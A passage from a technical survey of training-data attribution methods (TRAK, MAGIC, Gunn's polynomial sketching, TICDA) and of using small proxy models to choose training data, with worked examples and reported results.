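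The leave-one-out formula does little harm because its error is about √n times smaller than the effect. Linearisation's error is about as large as the effect itself, but this is true for both related and unrelated examples, so the gap between them remains. Random projection can close the gap. Shortening the gradients from d numbers to k multiplies the scores of related examples by k/d, but those of unrelated examples by only √(k/d). If k is a hundredth of d, the scores of related examples shrink a hundredfold and those of unrelated examples tenfold.

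Tong and colleagues checked this on a three-class classifier with 200 parameters. The table shows the 5th-percentile score among related pairs divided by the 95th-percentile score among unrelated pairs. A ratio above 1 means that the two groups' scores barely overlap.

| Quantity | Ratio |
|---|---|
| True effect of removal | 1.66 |
| After linearisation | 1.49 |
| After the leave-one-out formula | 1.49 |
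| After projection to 75% of the parameters | 1.42 |
| After projection to 50% | 1.11 |
| After projection to 25% | 0.89 |
| After projection to 10% | 0.42 |

A larger k is not always better for TRAK. The main theorems require fewer parameters than training examples, the reverse of the usual situation for neural networks, and they leave out the averaging over networks. Park and colleagues found that increasing k raised the LDS only up to a point and then lowered it, though the best k was larger when they averaged over more networks. Tong and colleagues did see similar damage from small projections on CIFAR-10.

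The linearisation error matters more to someone who needs to know how large an effect will be. In the small classifier, the 5th and 95th percentiles of the linearised effects for related pairs were 60% to 80% above those of the true effects. Ilyas and Engstrom found that TRAK's predictions in their tests weren't of the right order of magnitude. TRAK is therefore better at finding examples worth removing than at predicting how much their removal will change the output.

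### MAGIC: differentiating the whole training run

MAGIC avoids these approximations by differentiating through the real training procedure. Each training update is a formula that contains the example weights, so applying the chain rule across all the updates gives the derivative of the final output with respect to each example's weight. These derivatives form a metagradient, a gradient with respect to a choice made before training began.

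A run with one parameter θ and two steps shows how this works. The parameter starts at 0, and each step moves it halfway towards one example's value, with that movement multiplied by the example's weight. Example 1 has the value 4 and example 2 has the value 6. With both weights at 1, θ goes from 0 to 2 and then to 4. Let the output be the final θ, and work backwards:

- Example 2 moved θ from 2 to 4 in the last step, so the slope for its weight is 2.
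- A change in θ before the last step is half as large afterwards, because the step closes half of the distance to 6.
- Example 1 moved θ by 2 in the first step, and half of that survives, so the slope for its weight is 1.

With the two examples weighted w₁ and w₂, the output is 2w₁ + 3w₂ − w₁w₂. The slopes at the full training set exactly predict the effect of removing either example alone. Removing both lowers the output by 4, but the slopes predict 3. A linear datamodel fitted to random halves would have coefficients of 1.5 and 2.5, which correctly predict the effect of removing both examples but not of removing either alone. These coefficients differ from the slopes because the regression averages over a much wider region, while the slopes describe what happens close to the full training set.

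For a real network, the backward pass needs the state of training at every step, including the optimiser's internal values. Storing every state would take too much memory, so Ilyas and Engstrom use an algorithm called REPLAY, which saves a few states and recomputes the others as needed. In practice, MAGIC takes three to five times as much computation as the training run.

### Why training must be smooth

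The slope at a weight of 1 helps predict the effect of removing an example only if it stays roughly the same as the weight falls to 0. Training is smooth if small changes in the example weights cause only small changes in the slope, so that doubling a tiny change in a weight roughly doubles its effect. If the output jumps up and down instead, even an exact slope from MAGIC won't predict the effect of removal.

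Many standard training procedures aren't smooth. Small modifications can often fix this, though finding suitable ones can take work. For their language models, Ilyas and Engstrom added a positive constant inside a square root in the optimiser's update formula, because the metagradient could otherwise become enormous. They also suggest training normally for a few hundred steps and treating the result as the starting point, but MAGIC then cannot predict the effect of removing data from those first steps.

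Because of these changes, the slope and the prediction based on it describe the modified training procedure, so a developer who wants to use MAGIC has to train the model this way from the start.

### How would this very model have differed?

When the seed varies, the average squared error of any prediction g is

(g − average output)² + variance of the output between seeds.

The first part is the reducible error, which a better predictor could eliminate. The second part is irreducible, and MAGIC avoids it by fixing every random choice. The question then becomes how one particular model would have turned out, which Ilyas and Engstrom call single-model data attribution.

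A perfect answer to this question would also answer the usual one, since averaging the predictions for many seeds gives the average behaviour of the learning algorithm. But a perfect prediction of the average may be wrong about every individual model.

In April 2025, Ilyas and Engstrom tested MAGIC by removing random sets of training examples and retraining with everything else fixed. When they removed 1% of the CIFAR-10 images used to train a ResNet-9 classifier, the rank correlation between predicted and true losses was 0.96, compared with 0.25 for older methods. The correlation was 0.97 for Gemma-2B, a language model fine-tuned on roughly 270,000 instruction examples, while the older methods did no better than chance. MAGIC's predictions also had the right scale without adjustment.

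The comparison is somewhat unfair to the older methods, TRAK and EK-FAC, because they estimate how the learning algorithm behaves in general, while a test with fixed seeds also favors methods that capture the quirks of one model. Still, no earlier method had come close to this accuracy in predicting how removing data changes a single model's output.

Accuracy fell as Ilyas and Engstrom removed more data, up to 20%, because the straight line moves further from the curve it approximates. Chen, Golubovic and colleagues (2026) report this decline in a larger test, with ten seeds and 500 target images, in *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation*. On CIFAR-10, MAGIC's LDS was 0.91 when they removed 1% of the data and 0.78 when they removed 5%. For a language model with 92 million parameters fine-tuned on short stories, it was above 0.99 at both levels. How quickly the straight line loses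 accuracy therefore depends heavily on the training run. Gunn's method adds higher-order derivatives to follow the curve further.

The main differences in cost and assumptions are as follows.

| Method | Models to train | Cost of each further target | Main assumptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear datamodel | Thousands to hundreds of thousands | One regression | Effects add up across random subsets |
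| TRAK | About 5 to 100 | One gradient per model | Effects add up, and the trained network is nearly linear in its parameters |
| MAGIC | One | Three to five training runs | Effects add up near the full training set, and training is smooth |

MAGIC takes the least computation of the available options for one target but can take the most for many. Predictions for all 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images would take as much computation as 30,000 to 50,000 training runs.

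### Training from scratch

All the language-model results above are for fine-tuning, which starts from a trained network and takes relatively few steps. *MathaMAGICal* (Lee, Pokhrel and colleagues, November 2026) tested MAGIC on language models trained from scratch on a mixture of web text and arithmetic. The target was the loss on a kind of arithmetic problem absent from the training data.

MAGIC failed on the full run of their smaller model, which had 86 million parameters and took 30,518 steps. The gradient grew by 0.4% to 0.5% with each step backwards. Over the whole run, it grew by a factor of more than 10⁵⁰, beyond what 32-bit numbers can represent, and 45% of the scores were not finite. Capping the size of the gradient during the backward pass made every score finite but not accurate. The LDS was 0.22 for one seed and 0.17 for another, and with only 12 retrained subsets per seed, neither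 was distinguishable from chance.

The predictions were very accurate over short stretches of training. Lee and colleagues took four saved states of a model with 152 million parameters, trained each for 100 more steps, and computed the effect of removing data from those steps only. The median LDS over targets was at least 0.86 in all four cases and at least 0.99 in three. A method that needs less compute, because it compares gradients at a single saved state, scored close to zero on the same subsets. With the smaller model, the LDS was −0.08 over a stretch of 400 steps, though those steps also used smaller batches, which may have contributed.

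The scores for individual blocks of text were specific to one training run. When Lee and colleagues changed the seed, the batch size or the optimiser, the rank correlation between the old and new scores was at most 0.09. A score that predicts the effect of removing a block from one model almost perfectly can therefore be almost useless for predicting the effect in a new training run. Averaging over seeds would address this in principle, but each seed needs its own training run and backward pass.

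Lee and colleagues also removed whole kinds of data. The larger model could solve 17 of 200 test problems at the start. They then trained it for eight passes over 25,600 blocks, leaving out 3,200 blocks each time. At the end, it solved none of the problems when they had left out the worked examples, compared with 148 when they had left out random blocks.

The short-stretch scores gave little indication of this. Worked examples were more than twice as common among both the most helpful and the most harmful 5% of blocks as in the data overall. Their average score was close to zero, so adding up their scores would predict almost no effect from removing them all. This isn't a direct test of MAGIC, because the scores covered 100 steps and the removal covered eight passes. But adding up scores from short stretches to predict the effect of removing a large, chosen set of data would run into the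 same problem.

### Many targets from a few backward passes

Chen and colleagues (September 2026) looked for a way to avoid running MAGIC separately for each target. A backward pass starts from the gradient of one target's output, but it can also start from a weighted sum of many targets' gradients, in which case it returns the same weighted sum of their influence scores. With 500 targets, 50 passes give 50 different weighted sums of the 500 lists of scores.

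The next step approximates each target's list as a combination of those mixtures. Chen and colleagues use the closest combination, which is a projection. Finding it requires the inner product of each mixture with the target's list, which has not been computed. One additional forward pass per mixture gives these inner products for all the targets at once.

The best mixtures depend on the goal. One version, MAGE, minimises the total squared error in the scores, so it concentrates on the few targets with very large influences. Another, SPELL, is designed to give every target equal importance, as the LDS does. The table shows the LDS for 500 targets after removing 1% of the data.

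| Method | CIFAR-10, 50 passes | CIFAR-10, 100 passes | Stories, 50 passes | Stories, 100 passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAGE | 0.24 | 0.34 | 0.30 | 0.43 |
| SPELL | 0.34 | 0.45 | 0.39 | 0.55 |
| Best mixtures, found using the full scores | 0.39 | 0.52 | 0.46 | 0.61 |
| MAGIC, 500 passes | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.995 | 0.995 |

SPELL was better than using random mixtures or using the passes on individual targets, but with a fifth of the computation it reached only about half of MAGIC's accuracy. Choosing the mixtures better wouldn't help much, because even mixtures chosen with full knowledge of the scores did only slightly better. Different targets seem to depend on the training data in too many ways for 50 or 100 lists to describe them all. A small overall error can also be misleading. With 100 passes on CIFAR-10, MAGE captured about 97% of the total squared influence, but its LDS was 0.34.

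### Removing rows from a model's context

Some models use labelled examples without training on them. A tabular foundation model, for example, predicts a new row's label from a table of labelled rows in its context. Measuring the effect of removing one row takes only one more run of the model, but doing this for every row in a context of thousands takes thousands of runs. The usual influence function doesn't apply, because the rows never change the model's parameters.

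Benihaddadene, Bhan and colleagues (2026), in *TICDA*, proposed a surrogate for this case in October 2026. They run the model once and save its internal representation of every row. They then fit a ridge regression (a linear regression with a penalty on large coefficients) that predicts the labels from these representations. This gives them parameters that do depend on the rows. If mᵢ is the representation of row i, rᵢ is the regression's error on it, and m and r are the same quantities for the target, the influence of row i is

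(m · H⁻¹mᵢ)(r · rᵢ),

where H is the regression's curvature matrix. As in TRAK, one factor measures how well the row matches the target and the other depends on prediction errors.

The method ignores that removing a row also changes the representations of the target and all the remaining rows, because the model computes each representation from the whole context. Benihaddadene and colleagues measured this change for a model called TabICL and found that it was about 3% of a representation's size with 512 rows and 0.5% with 4,096, falling roughly in inverse proportion to the number of rows. A small change in every representation could still matter, since the effect of removing one row is itself small.

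Across 38 datasets, the rank correlation between TICDA's scores and the measured effects of removing single rows was 0.67 for TabICL and 0.79 for another model, TabDPT. A much slower method that reruns the model on many partial contexts scored 0.65 and 0.91, while TICDA took less than three seconds. However, TICDA's correlations are for self-influence, which estimates a row's effect on the loss for its own label. The correlation on TabICL was only 0.33 for a row's average effect on other targets, which is closer to what a removal predictor needs. None of these tests used more than 4,096 rows.

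Self-influence is well suited to finding wrong labels. When Benihaddadene and colleagues corrupted 20% of the labels, TICDA identified them better than any alternative for TabICL. For TabDPT, it did slightly worse than removing each row and rerunning the model. The team also used the average effect on validation rows to decide which rows to drop from the context. With 20% of the labels again wrong, dropping rows according to a single ranking eventually made predictions worse than using the full context. Recomputing the scores after dropping each 5% of the rows kept accuracy at or above its original level, presumably because a row's value depends on which others remain.

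## A removal predictor with a provable error bound

MAGIC loses accuracy as removals grow because it extrapolates linearly from the full training set. In a paper from April 2026, revised in June, Sam Gunn argues more broadly that a surrogate of fixed form has an error that extra computation cannot remove. For the two duplicate photographs, the best linear datamodel at a sampling fraction of one half has an average squared error of 0.0625, whether we fit it to a thousand subsets or a million. Gunn accepts that additivity can be a good approximation for random removals. It is weakest when someone removes many closely related examples.

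The objection is weaker against flexible surrogates such as tensor trains and RBF kernels, whose errors can keep falling as we fit them to more retrained models. But the accuracy of these surrogates is an average over random subsets, with no guarantee for a given removal, so they can still be far off when we choose which data to remove. Gunn's scheme bounds the error for any single removal, as long as training meets a condition called stability.

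### The output as a power series

Gunn gives each training example i a downweight wᵢ between 0 and 1, and multiplies the example's loss during training by 1 − wᵢ. Ordinary training has every downweight at 0, and removing an example means setting its downweight to 1. As in MAGIC, every random choice is fixed, so the output on a target is a function f(w). Near the full training set we can write it as a power series:

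f(w) = f(0) + Σ aᵢwᵢ + Σ bᵢⱼwᵢwⱼ + (third-order terms) + …

MAGIC computes the coefficients aᵢ exactly and ignores the rest. Suppose there are two training examples that largely overlap, and

f(w) = 2 − 0.2w₁ − 0.2w₂ − w₁w₂.

| Removed | First-order prediction | True output |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Either one | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| Both | 1.6 | 0.6 |

The first-order prediction is exact when either example is removed alone, but when both are removed it gives a drop of 0.4 instead of the true 1.4. The missing 1.0 is the second-order term, which is zero unless both examples are downweighted.

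Heo and colleagues also add a second-order term, but they assume that the parameter shift from removing several examples is the sum of the shifts from removing each one alone. Gunn's series does not need this assumption because it covers the whole computation from the downweights, through training, to the output.

The obstacle is the number of coefficients. With 50,000 training images, the table of second-order terms has 2.5 billion entries, and the table of third-order terms has 125 trillion. Gunn therefore stores random mixtures of the coefficients, called sketches, without ever computing them individually.

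### Training with polynomials in place of numbers

The scheme has a preparation stage, in steps 1 to 4, and a prediction stage.

1. Draw a random direction ψ, a list with one complex number for each training example, scaled to have length 1.
2. Set each downweight to ψᵢz, where z is a symbol with no value, and run the training procedure. Every number in the run becomes a polynomial in z. Drop all powers above zˢ, where s is small, such as 3.
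3. Store the final parameters. Each one is now a short polynomial.
4. Repeat for k random directions.
5. To predict an output, run each stored model on the target, again with polynomials. The result is q₀ + q₁z + … + qₛzˢ.
6. Add up the complex conjugates of ψᵢ over the removed examples. For each order r, raise that sum to the power r, multiply it by qᵣ and by a known constant, and average over the k directions. The prediction is the sum of these averages.

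In step 6, multiplying by the conjugates cancels, on average, every coefficient that involves an example outside the removed set. Take the direction ψ = (0.6, 0.8i) in the two-example case. Training gives

f(zψ) = 2 − (0.12 + 0.16i)z − 0.48i z².

To predict the removal of both examples, we use the sum of the conjugates, 0.6 − 0.8i. With two examples, the constants are 2 for the first order and 3 for the second. The first-order estimate is −0.4, which happens to be exact. The real part of the second-order estimate is −1.38, but the true value is −1, so the predicted output is 0.22 instead of 0.6. The direction (0.8, −0.6) gives a much worse prediction, 2.04. Predictions from single directions are this noisy, but their average over all directions is exactly 0.6.

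A few directions can produce extreme estimates, so Gunn splits the directions into batches, averages each batch and takes the median of the averages. The directions also have to be complex, because the squares of random complex numbers average to zero. The square of a real number is never negative, so with real directions the second-order effect of one example would add error to the estimate for another.

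Polynomial arithmetic multiplies the computation needed for a training run by roughly s log s. The calculation runs forward with training, so unlike MAGIC's backward pass, it doesn't need to save or recompute earlier states.

### Choosing the question afterwards

A MAGIC user has to pick the target before the backward pass. Gunn's stored polynomials describe the model's parameters, and the measurement isn't needed until step 5, so the same k runs can be used for every image in a test set, or for a picture that the model generates a year later and an artist complains about. Gunn points out that this would be an advantage even if effects were perfectly additive.

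### What the theorem promises

Let T⁽ʳ⁾ be the table of all coefficients of order r, and ‖T⁽ʳ⁾‖ the square root of the sum of their squares. The function f is stable if there is a function α such that

‖T⁽ʳ⁾‖ ≤ α(B)/Bʳ

for every B > 0 and every r ≥ 1. If α(B) is finite for every B, the coefficients eventually shrink faster than any geometric sequence, and a short series can stand in for the full one. The condition resembles continuity, which requires small changes in the downweights to cause small changes in the output. It is stricter, though, because it limits all the coefficients taken together, while continuity limits only their combined effect in any one direction.

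Gunn's main theorem concerns removing any set D of up to d examples, with any measurement that makes f stable. With probability at least 1 − δ,

|prediction − true output without D| ≤ ε · α(4√d).

Preparation takes about log(1/δ)/ε² times as much computation as one training run. Prediction takes about that many times the computation of evaluating the model once, and storage takes about that many times the space of one model. These estimates leave out smaller factors that depend on log(1/ε). The 1/ε² factor is typical of averaging, since halving the noise requires four times as many directions.

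With a failure probability of 1%, log(1/δ) is about 4.6. The last column uses the constants in Gunn's proof, which are probably pessimistic.

| ε | 1/ε² | Factor, ignoring constants | Directions, with the proof's constants |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 100 | 460 | 82,000 |
| 0.01 | 10,000 | 46,000 | 8.6 million |

Even 460 stored models are a lot when the model is large. With a billion parameters and s = 3, the stored polynomials would take up about 11 terabytes at 32-bit precision, compared with 4 gigabytes for the model itself. Each prediction would require running 460 stored models.

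The failure probability applies to each prediction separately. To make all of a million predictions accurate with 99% probability, we would need only about four times as many directions as for one. The removals must be chosen without looking at the predictions. A search for the set with the largest predicted effect will tend to find sets whose predictions are wrong by chance, so the number of predictions has to include every set in the search.

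### How much the bound depends on α

The theorem limits the error to ε times α(4√d), and α can grow very quickly with the number of removed examples. If ‖T⁽ʳ⁾‖ is exactly 2 to the power −r^1.5, which has the same general shape as the decay Gunn measured, the smallest possible values of α are as follows.

| Examples removed | α(4√d) |
|---|---|
| 1 | 2.3 |
| 10 | 150 |
| 18 | 1,080 |
| 100 | 5.2 million |

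At ε = 0.1, the bound would be useful for one removal but meaningless for 18. Actual errors may be far smaller than the bound, but the evidence for that comes from experiments, not the theorem.

Large redundant groups are also difficult. If an output is 1 until all ten copies of a photograph are gone, then f = 1 − w₁w₂…w₁₀. The first term after the constant has order ten, so a series that stops at order three predicts no effect from removing all ten. Raising s to 10 would include the term, but for any practical number of directions, the proof's limit on the noise would then be far larger than the effect. The theorem still holds, because α is enormous for this function. A real network may respond more gradually to fractional weights, but any output that hardly changes until a group is almost gone has the same problem. So Gunn's scheme improves on additivity for closely related examples mainly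 when their interactions are low-order.

Random removals are hard to predict for a different reason, which is that their effects are small relative to the noise in the prediction. Let L be ‖T⁽¹⁾‖. If the first-order coefficients average about zero, removing d random examples from n typically changes the output by about L√(d/n), while the noise in the first-order prediction is about L√(d/2k). The two are equal when k is half of n, and even then the correlation between the predicted and true first-order effects is only about 0.7. For CIFAR-10 that would take 25,000 training runs. A group of related examples can have a much larger effect for its size, because its coefficients tend to have the same sign. The scheme is therefore better suited to chosen removals than to the random subsets used in the LDS, whereas roughly the reverse is true of a linear datamodel.

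### The tests on microgpt

Gunn examined whether stability holds in practice on a very small model. Karpathy's *microgpt* is a 200-line Python program that contains everything needed to train and run a GPT-style language model. According to The Daily Compress' *microgpt* (2026), the model has one layer and 4,192 parameters. It learns from a list of about 32,000 names to generate names one letter at a time, and trains for 1,000 steps on one name each.

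Gunn made two changes to make training smoother. The first replaced the ReLU, a function with a sharp corner, with a rounded version called the GELU. The second increased a small constant in the optimiser from 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻³ and moved it inside a square root, much as Ilyas and Engstrom had done. The results therefore apply to this modified program.

The first experiment estimated ‖T⁽ʳ⁾‖ for orders up to 100, using the loss on random training names as the output. The estimates fell roughly as 2^(−c·r^1.5) for some constant c, which is faster than any geometric sequence. If the trend continues beyond order 100, α(B) is finite for every B. This is good evidence for stability in this program, but it doesn't show whether α is small enough for the bound to be useful.

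The second experiment removed the 18 names that contain the letter "x" and measured the loss on the name "max". Gunn retrained with the downweight of all 18 names set to values from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1, then compared the resulting losses with the exact series cut off at different orders. The first-order line fit poorly near full removal, but adding higher-order terms made the predictions accurate.

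The last experiment tested the whole scheme on the same removal, using 500 random directions and series of order one, two and three. The noise grew with the order, which is consistent with the theory for a removal of this size, but the higher-order predictions were still more accurate than the first-order one. The third-order prediction was closer to the true value than the exact third-order series was, which Gunn attributes to chance.

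These experiments cover only one target and one removal, which should have a large effect. The model trained on twice as many names as the 500 directions, so retraining without each name in turn would have taken only twice as many runs, each using less compute. Gunn calls the experiments extremely minimal and did not study how α changes with the size of the model or the training set.

### Evidence from larger models

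No published experiment has applied the full scheme to the training data of a larger model. Results on MAGIC suggest what would happen, because the derivatives it computes are, apart from their sign, the first-order coefficients of Gunn's series. In Lee and colleagues' full training run, these derivatives became too large for the computer to represent. In such a run, α would be so large that the bound would be uninformative, and the polynomials would probably overflow as well. Over short stretches of training, the first-order predictions were usually accurate, so the higher-order terms must have been small for the removals tested. Stability probably depends on the length and smoothness of training, and a developer may have to design the run to be stable.

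Chen and colleagues used Gunn's forward calculation but kept only the first-order term. Their CIFAR-10 classifier would be a better test of the higher-order terms than their language model, for which the first-order prediction was already almost perfect.

The closest follow-up, *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution* (Liaw, Mehta and colleagues, 2026), applies the scheme to predict how a language model's output would change if one piece of its prompt were missing. A single run of the model replaces the training run in Gunn's scheme, so experiments take far less compute. To remove a piece gradually, they multiply the model's attention to it by 1 − w. They note that other ways of fading out text might not be stable.

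Liaw and colleagues also improve the sketch by running backpropagation, the standard way to compute gradients, with polynomials in place of numbers. This gives the first-order coefficient of every piece exactly and reduces the noise in the higher orders. The remaining noise is small for most pieces because stability limits its total over all of them. The algorithm identifies the few pieces with the noisiest estimates and measures their effects directly by running the model without each one.

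For a fixed failure probability, the new method needs a number of model calls proportional to √log(1/ε)/ε, however long the prompt is. A direct adaptation of Gunn's scheme would need about log(n)/ε² for n pieces. Ignoring constants, with 100,000 pieces and ε = 0.01, the new method would need about 215 calls and the adaptation about 115,000. But with the constants in the proof and a failure probability of 1%, the new method would need more than 110,000 calls, so removing each piece in turn would take fewer calls. Liaw and colleagues also prove that no method with the same kind of access to the model can improve on their formula by more than a constant factor.

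Their experiment used Llama-3.2-1B, a language model with about a billion parameters. The prompt contained 12 short passages and a question about what colour a heated coating turns, and only the seventh passage had the answer. They measured that passage's effect directly and sketched the other 11, using eight random directions in each of 128 trials. The estimated size of the coefficients fell over the four orders they measured, which is consistent with stability. With the same number of directions, their estimates were less noisy than those from a direct adaptation of Gunn's method.

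Four orders are much weaker evidence than Gunn's hundred, and the stability test left out the passage that mattered most. Liaw and colleagues acknowledge that with 12 passages it may be faster to remove each one and rerun the model.

Applying the improvement to training data would require a backward pass through training. Backpropagation has to start from a known output, so the user would again have to choose the measurement before the compute-intensive stage. The better formula also covers only the removal of one piece at a time, or of one of several groups fixed in advance, whereas Gunn's theorem covers any set of examples chosen later.

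## Fitting the surrogate on small models to choose data for large ones

Simulating even a few hundred removals on a large language model would take too much computation. Researchers therefore run the simulations on a much smaller model, called a proxy, and apply the results to the large one. They usually do this to choose training data rather than to predict the effect of a deletion.

The proxy's response to a change in the training data has to carry over to the large model. If replacing one dataset with another lowers the proxy's loss on a target, the same replacement should lower the large model's loss too. The proxy doesn't have to perform as well as the large model, and it will make more mistakes whatever data it trains on.

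### How closely small models follow large ones

In 2025, Khaddaj and colleagues trained language models with about 40 million to 760 million parameters on ten datasets. Six came from existing collections, such as Wikipedia, books and Markdown code. Selection algorithms had picked the other four from web text, and one contained the text that an algorithm rated most harmful to performance. They measured every model's loss on six test sets. For each test set, they computed the correlation across the ten datasets between the small models' losses and those of the largest model.

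The correlation was generally high, even for a proxy trained with 175 times less compute than the large model. (An appendix gives 85 times for what seems to be the same comparison.) At 370 times less compute, it was still high on four test sets but weaker on SQuAD (a reading test) and TriviaQA (a trivia quiz). On two multiple-choice tests, the small models' losses tracked those of the large model even though the small models scored no better than random guessing.

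These datasets differ far more than a web crawl with and without one artist's work, and large differences are easier to rank. The results were also less consistent for individual questions. Small and large models responded alike on most questions in HellaSwag, a sentence-completion test, but on fewer SQuAD questions.

A smaller experiment on CIFAR-10 is closer to the removals in earlier sections. Khaddaj and colleagues trained two image classifiers, one with 0.7 million parameters and one with 45 million, on subsets of the training images. Some subsets left out up to 10% of the images, chosen at random, by influence or by similarity to a target. Others left out up to three-quarters of the target's class. For each of four targets, the large classifier's average margin was roughly a linear function of the small one's. When the relationship is roughly linear, someone could retrain the large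 model on a few subsets, fit the line, and use it to convert the small model's results into predictions for the large one.

They also computed TRAK scores on small image classifiers and tested how well those scores predicted the outputs of retrained large classifiers. On ImageNet, the LDS fell only from 0.21 to 0.19 with proxies up to 1,000 times smaller. However, even the large model's own scores predicted its outputs poorly, so there was little accuracy to lose.

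### Choosing data by sorting the weights

Engstrom, Feldmann and Mądry (2024), in *DsDm*, used a linear datamodel to choose training data for language models. They wanted the k training examples that would give the lowest average loss on a set of m target examples. If θₓ is the list of datamodel weights for target x, the predicted average loss after training on a subset z is, apart from a constant,

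(1/m) Σₓ θₓ·z = w·z,

where w is the average of the m lists of weights. Because the datamodel is additive, the subset with the lowest predicted loss contains the k examples with the smallest entries in w, and a computer can find it by sorting.

The candidates were 217 million pieces of text, each 1,024 tokens long, from a large web crawl called C4. Estimating the weights by regression would have taken thousands of training runs, so Engstrom and colleagues used TRAK with four proxy models of 125 million parameters each. Each proxy trained on a random 38% of the candidates.

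They first chose data for one task at a time and trained new models of the same size as the proxies. On all four tasks, the chosen data worked better than random data, and the new models matched a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained on random data with ten times the compute. Smaller, more selective sets worked better than larger ones, even though the models repeated the text more often. Training on the lowest-ranked text was much worse than training on random text.

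Engstrom and colleagues then chose one dataset for three tasks together (SQuAD, LAMBADA and Jeopardy) and used it to train models with up to 1.3 billion parameters. They tested these models on 15 other benchmarks. For comparison, they trained models on random text and on text chosen by a common kind of quality filter, a classifier that picks text similar to Wikipedia, books and selected web pages. The table gives average accuracy in percent, with three benchmarks in each category.

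| Category | DsDm, 1.3B | Random, 1.3B | Quality filter, 1.3B | Random, 1.8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common-sense reasoning | 54.4 | 54.8 | 55.8 | 56.4 |
| Language understanding | 60.5 | 61.2 | 59.4 | 63.1 |
| Reading comprehension | 33.0 | 27.1 | 27.6 | 29.3 |
| Symbolic problems | 9.4 | 9.0 | 3.4 | 7.2 |
| World knowledge | 34.3 | 29.7 | 31.8 | 35.4 |
| All 15 benchmarks | 38.3 | 36.3 | 35.6 | 38.3 |

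The model in the last column took twice as much compute to train, so on average choosing the data helped as much as doubling the compute. But the whole gain came from reading comprehension and world knowledge, the categories most like SQuAD and Jeopardy. In the other three categories, DsDm did about as well as random data. The quality filter did slightly worse than random data overall, and it still didn't beat it when Engstrom and colleagues gave the filter the same three target tasks.

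The choice of target tasks can also reduce accuracy on other tasks. Models trained on data chosen only for LAMBADA, which tests whether a model can predict the last word of a passage, were less accurate on world knowledge than models trained on random data.

### The compute saved and the compute spent

Choosing the data took about 1.2 billion forward and backward passes through a 125-million-parameter model. At the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token, that is about 9 × 10²⁰ operations. Training the 1.3-billion-parameter model took 2 × 10²⁰, so choosing the data took more than four times as much compute as the training run it improved.

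Selecting the data takes the same amount of compute however large the final model is, but the compute it saves grows with the model. If the chosen data still improved the model as much as doubling the training compute, selection would save as much compute as it used in a single run at about 3 billion parameters. Engstrom and colleagues point out that the gradients can also be stored and reused for many models and targets, which reduces the compute needed for each.

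Khaddaj and colleagues later tested how small the proxy could be by choosing data for a 760-million-parameter model with proxies of 125 million, 350 million and 760 million parameters. All three beat random selection, but the benefit began to shrink once the proxy's training compute fell to about a quarter of the large model's. Far smaller proxies worked for comparing ten whole datasets. Ranking 80 million individual texts is harder because most of them differ only slightly in value.

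### Why the best-looking examples disappoint

Sorting by estimated weight picks both good examples and examples whose estimates happen to be too favourable. Suppose we want the best two of six training examples. The table shows how much each one would actually lower the target loss, in arbitrary units, alongside a noisy surrogate's estimate.

| Example | True benefit | Error | Estimated benefit |
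|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | −2 | 3 |
| 2 | 4 | +1 | 5 |
| 3 | 3 | −1 | 2 |
| 4 | 2 | +3 | 5 |
| 5 | 1 | −3 | −2 |
| 6 | 0 | +2 | 2 |

The errors average zero, so the surrogate isn't biased overall. We choose examples 2 and 4, which have an estimated total of 10 but a true total of 6. A random pair would give 5 on average, so we expected to gain 5 over a random pair but gained 1. The best pair, examples 1 and 2, would have given 9.

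Statisticians call this the winner's curse or the optimizer's curse. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) gives a formula for the average amount by which the best-looking of K candidates exceeds its true value:

(1 − h²) × σ × κ.

Here σ is the standard deviation of the estimates, h² is the share of their variance that reflects real differences, and κ is the number of standard deviations by which the best of K estimates typically beats the average. As K grows, so do κ and the amount by which the chosen candidate is expected to fall short of its estimate.

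The same reasoning applies to choosing the best tenth of a large pool. If true weights and errors both follow normal distributions, and the errors have four times the variance of the true weights, then h² is 0.2. Measured in standard deviations of the true weights, the chosen examples' estimated weights average 3.9 above the pool mean, but their true weights average only 0.8 above it. With perfect estimates, the chosen tenth would average 1.75 above the mean. The selection is still useful, but its predicted benefit is five times too large.

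Multiplying every estimate by 0.2 would correct the prediction without changing which examples we choose. *Valuing Winners* (2026), which studies the same problem in randomised experiments, notes that the loss from a poor choice depends only on which option someone picks, not on its estimate. Inflated estimates therefore harm data selection only if they lead us to choose the wrong examples.

That harm is greater when some weights are noisier than others. Suppose the errors have a standard deviation of 0.5 in half the pool and 3 in the other half, while the true weights vary equally in both. About 96% of the tenth with the best estimated weights then comes from the noisy half, and the true benefit is only 0.5. Shrinking each estimate according to its reliability before selecting raises the benefit to about 1.3. Averaging scores over several proxies lets us estimate that reliability, since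 a weight that changes greatly from one proxy to the next is probably noisy.

A second problem, which would remain even with perfectly estimated weights, is that a linear surrogate assumes a text helps equally however many similar texts are already in the subset. If 1% of a web crawl consists of questions and answers, a random subset of 20 million texts will almost always contain between 0.99% and 1.01%. A subset chosen to improve SQuAD might contain ten times as much, and random subsets provide no evidence about whether the last of those texts would help as much as the first. The surrogate therefore keeps choosing near-duplicates after they have stopped being useful. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (2026) proves a similar result for predictors in general. A predictor can have a very low average error on past data and a large error in some rare region, and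 an optimiser will choose from that region if the error makes it look attractive.

DsDm measured its reported gains on models trained on the chosen data, so they are not inflated in this way. Anyone who uses a surrogate to choose data needs to do the same check, by training a model on the chosen data and comparing it with one trained on random data.

### Larger tests of small proxies

Developers often use small proxy models to choose between a few whole datasets. This avoids sorting millions of noisy weights, although the dataset that looks best can still do so partly by chance. In *DataDecide*, Magnusson, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) trained 1,050 language models on 25 collections of text, with 14 model sizes from 4 million to 1 billion parameters and three seeds for each. For every pair of collections, they checked whether the one that was better for a small model was also better for the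 largest. Comparisons between models with 150 million parameters identified the better collection in about 80% of the 300 pairs and were wrong in about 60. Eight methods that extrapolated from several model sizes did no better for the same compute.

For small models, the probability of the correct answer was often a better guide than the share of questions answered correctly. This fits Khaddaj and colleagues' finding that models at chance accuracy can still be informative. But loss on generic text is only weakly related to benchmark performance, according to *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics*, which used the same collections.

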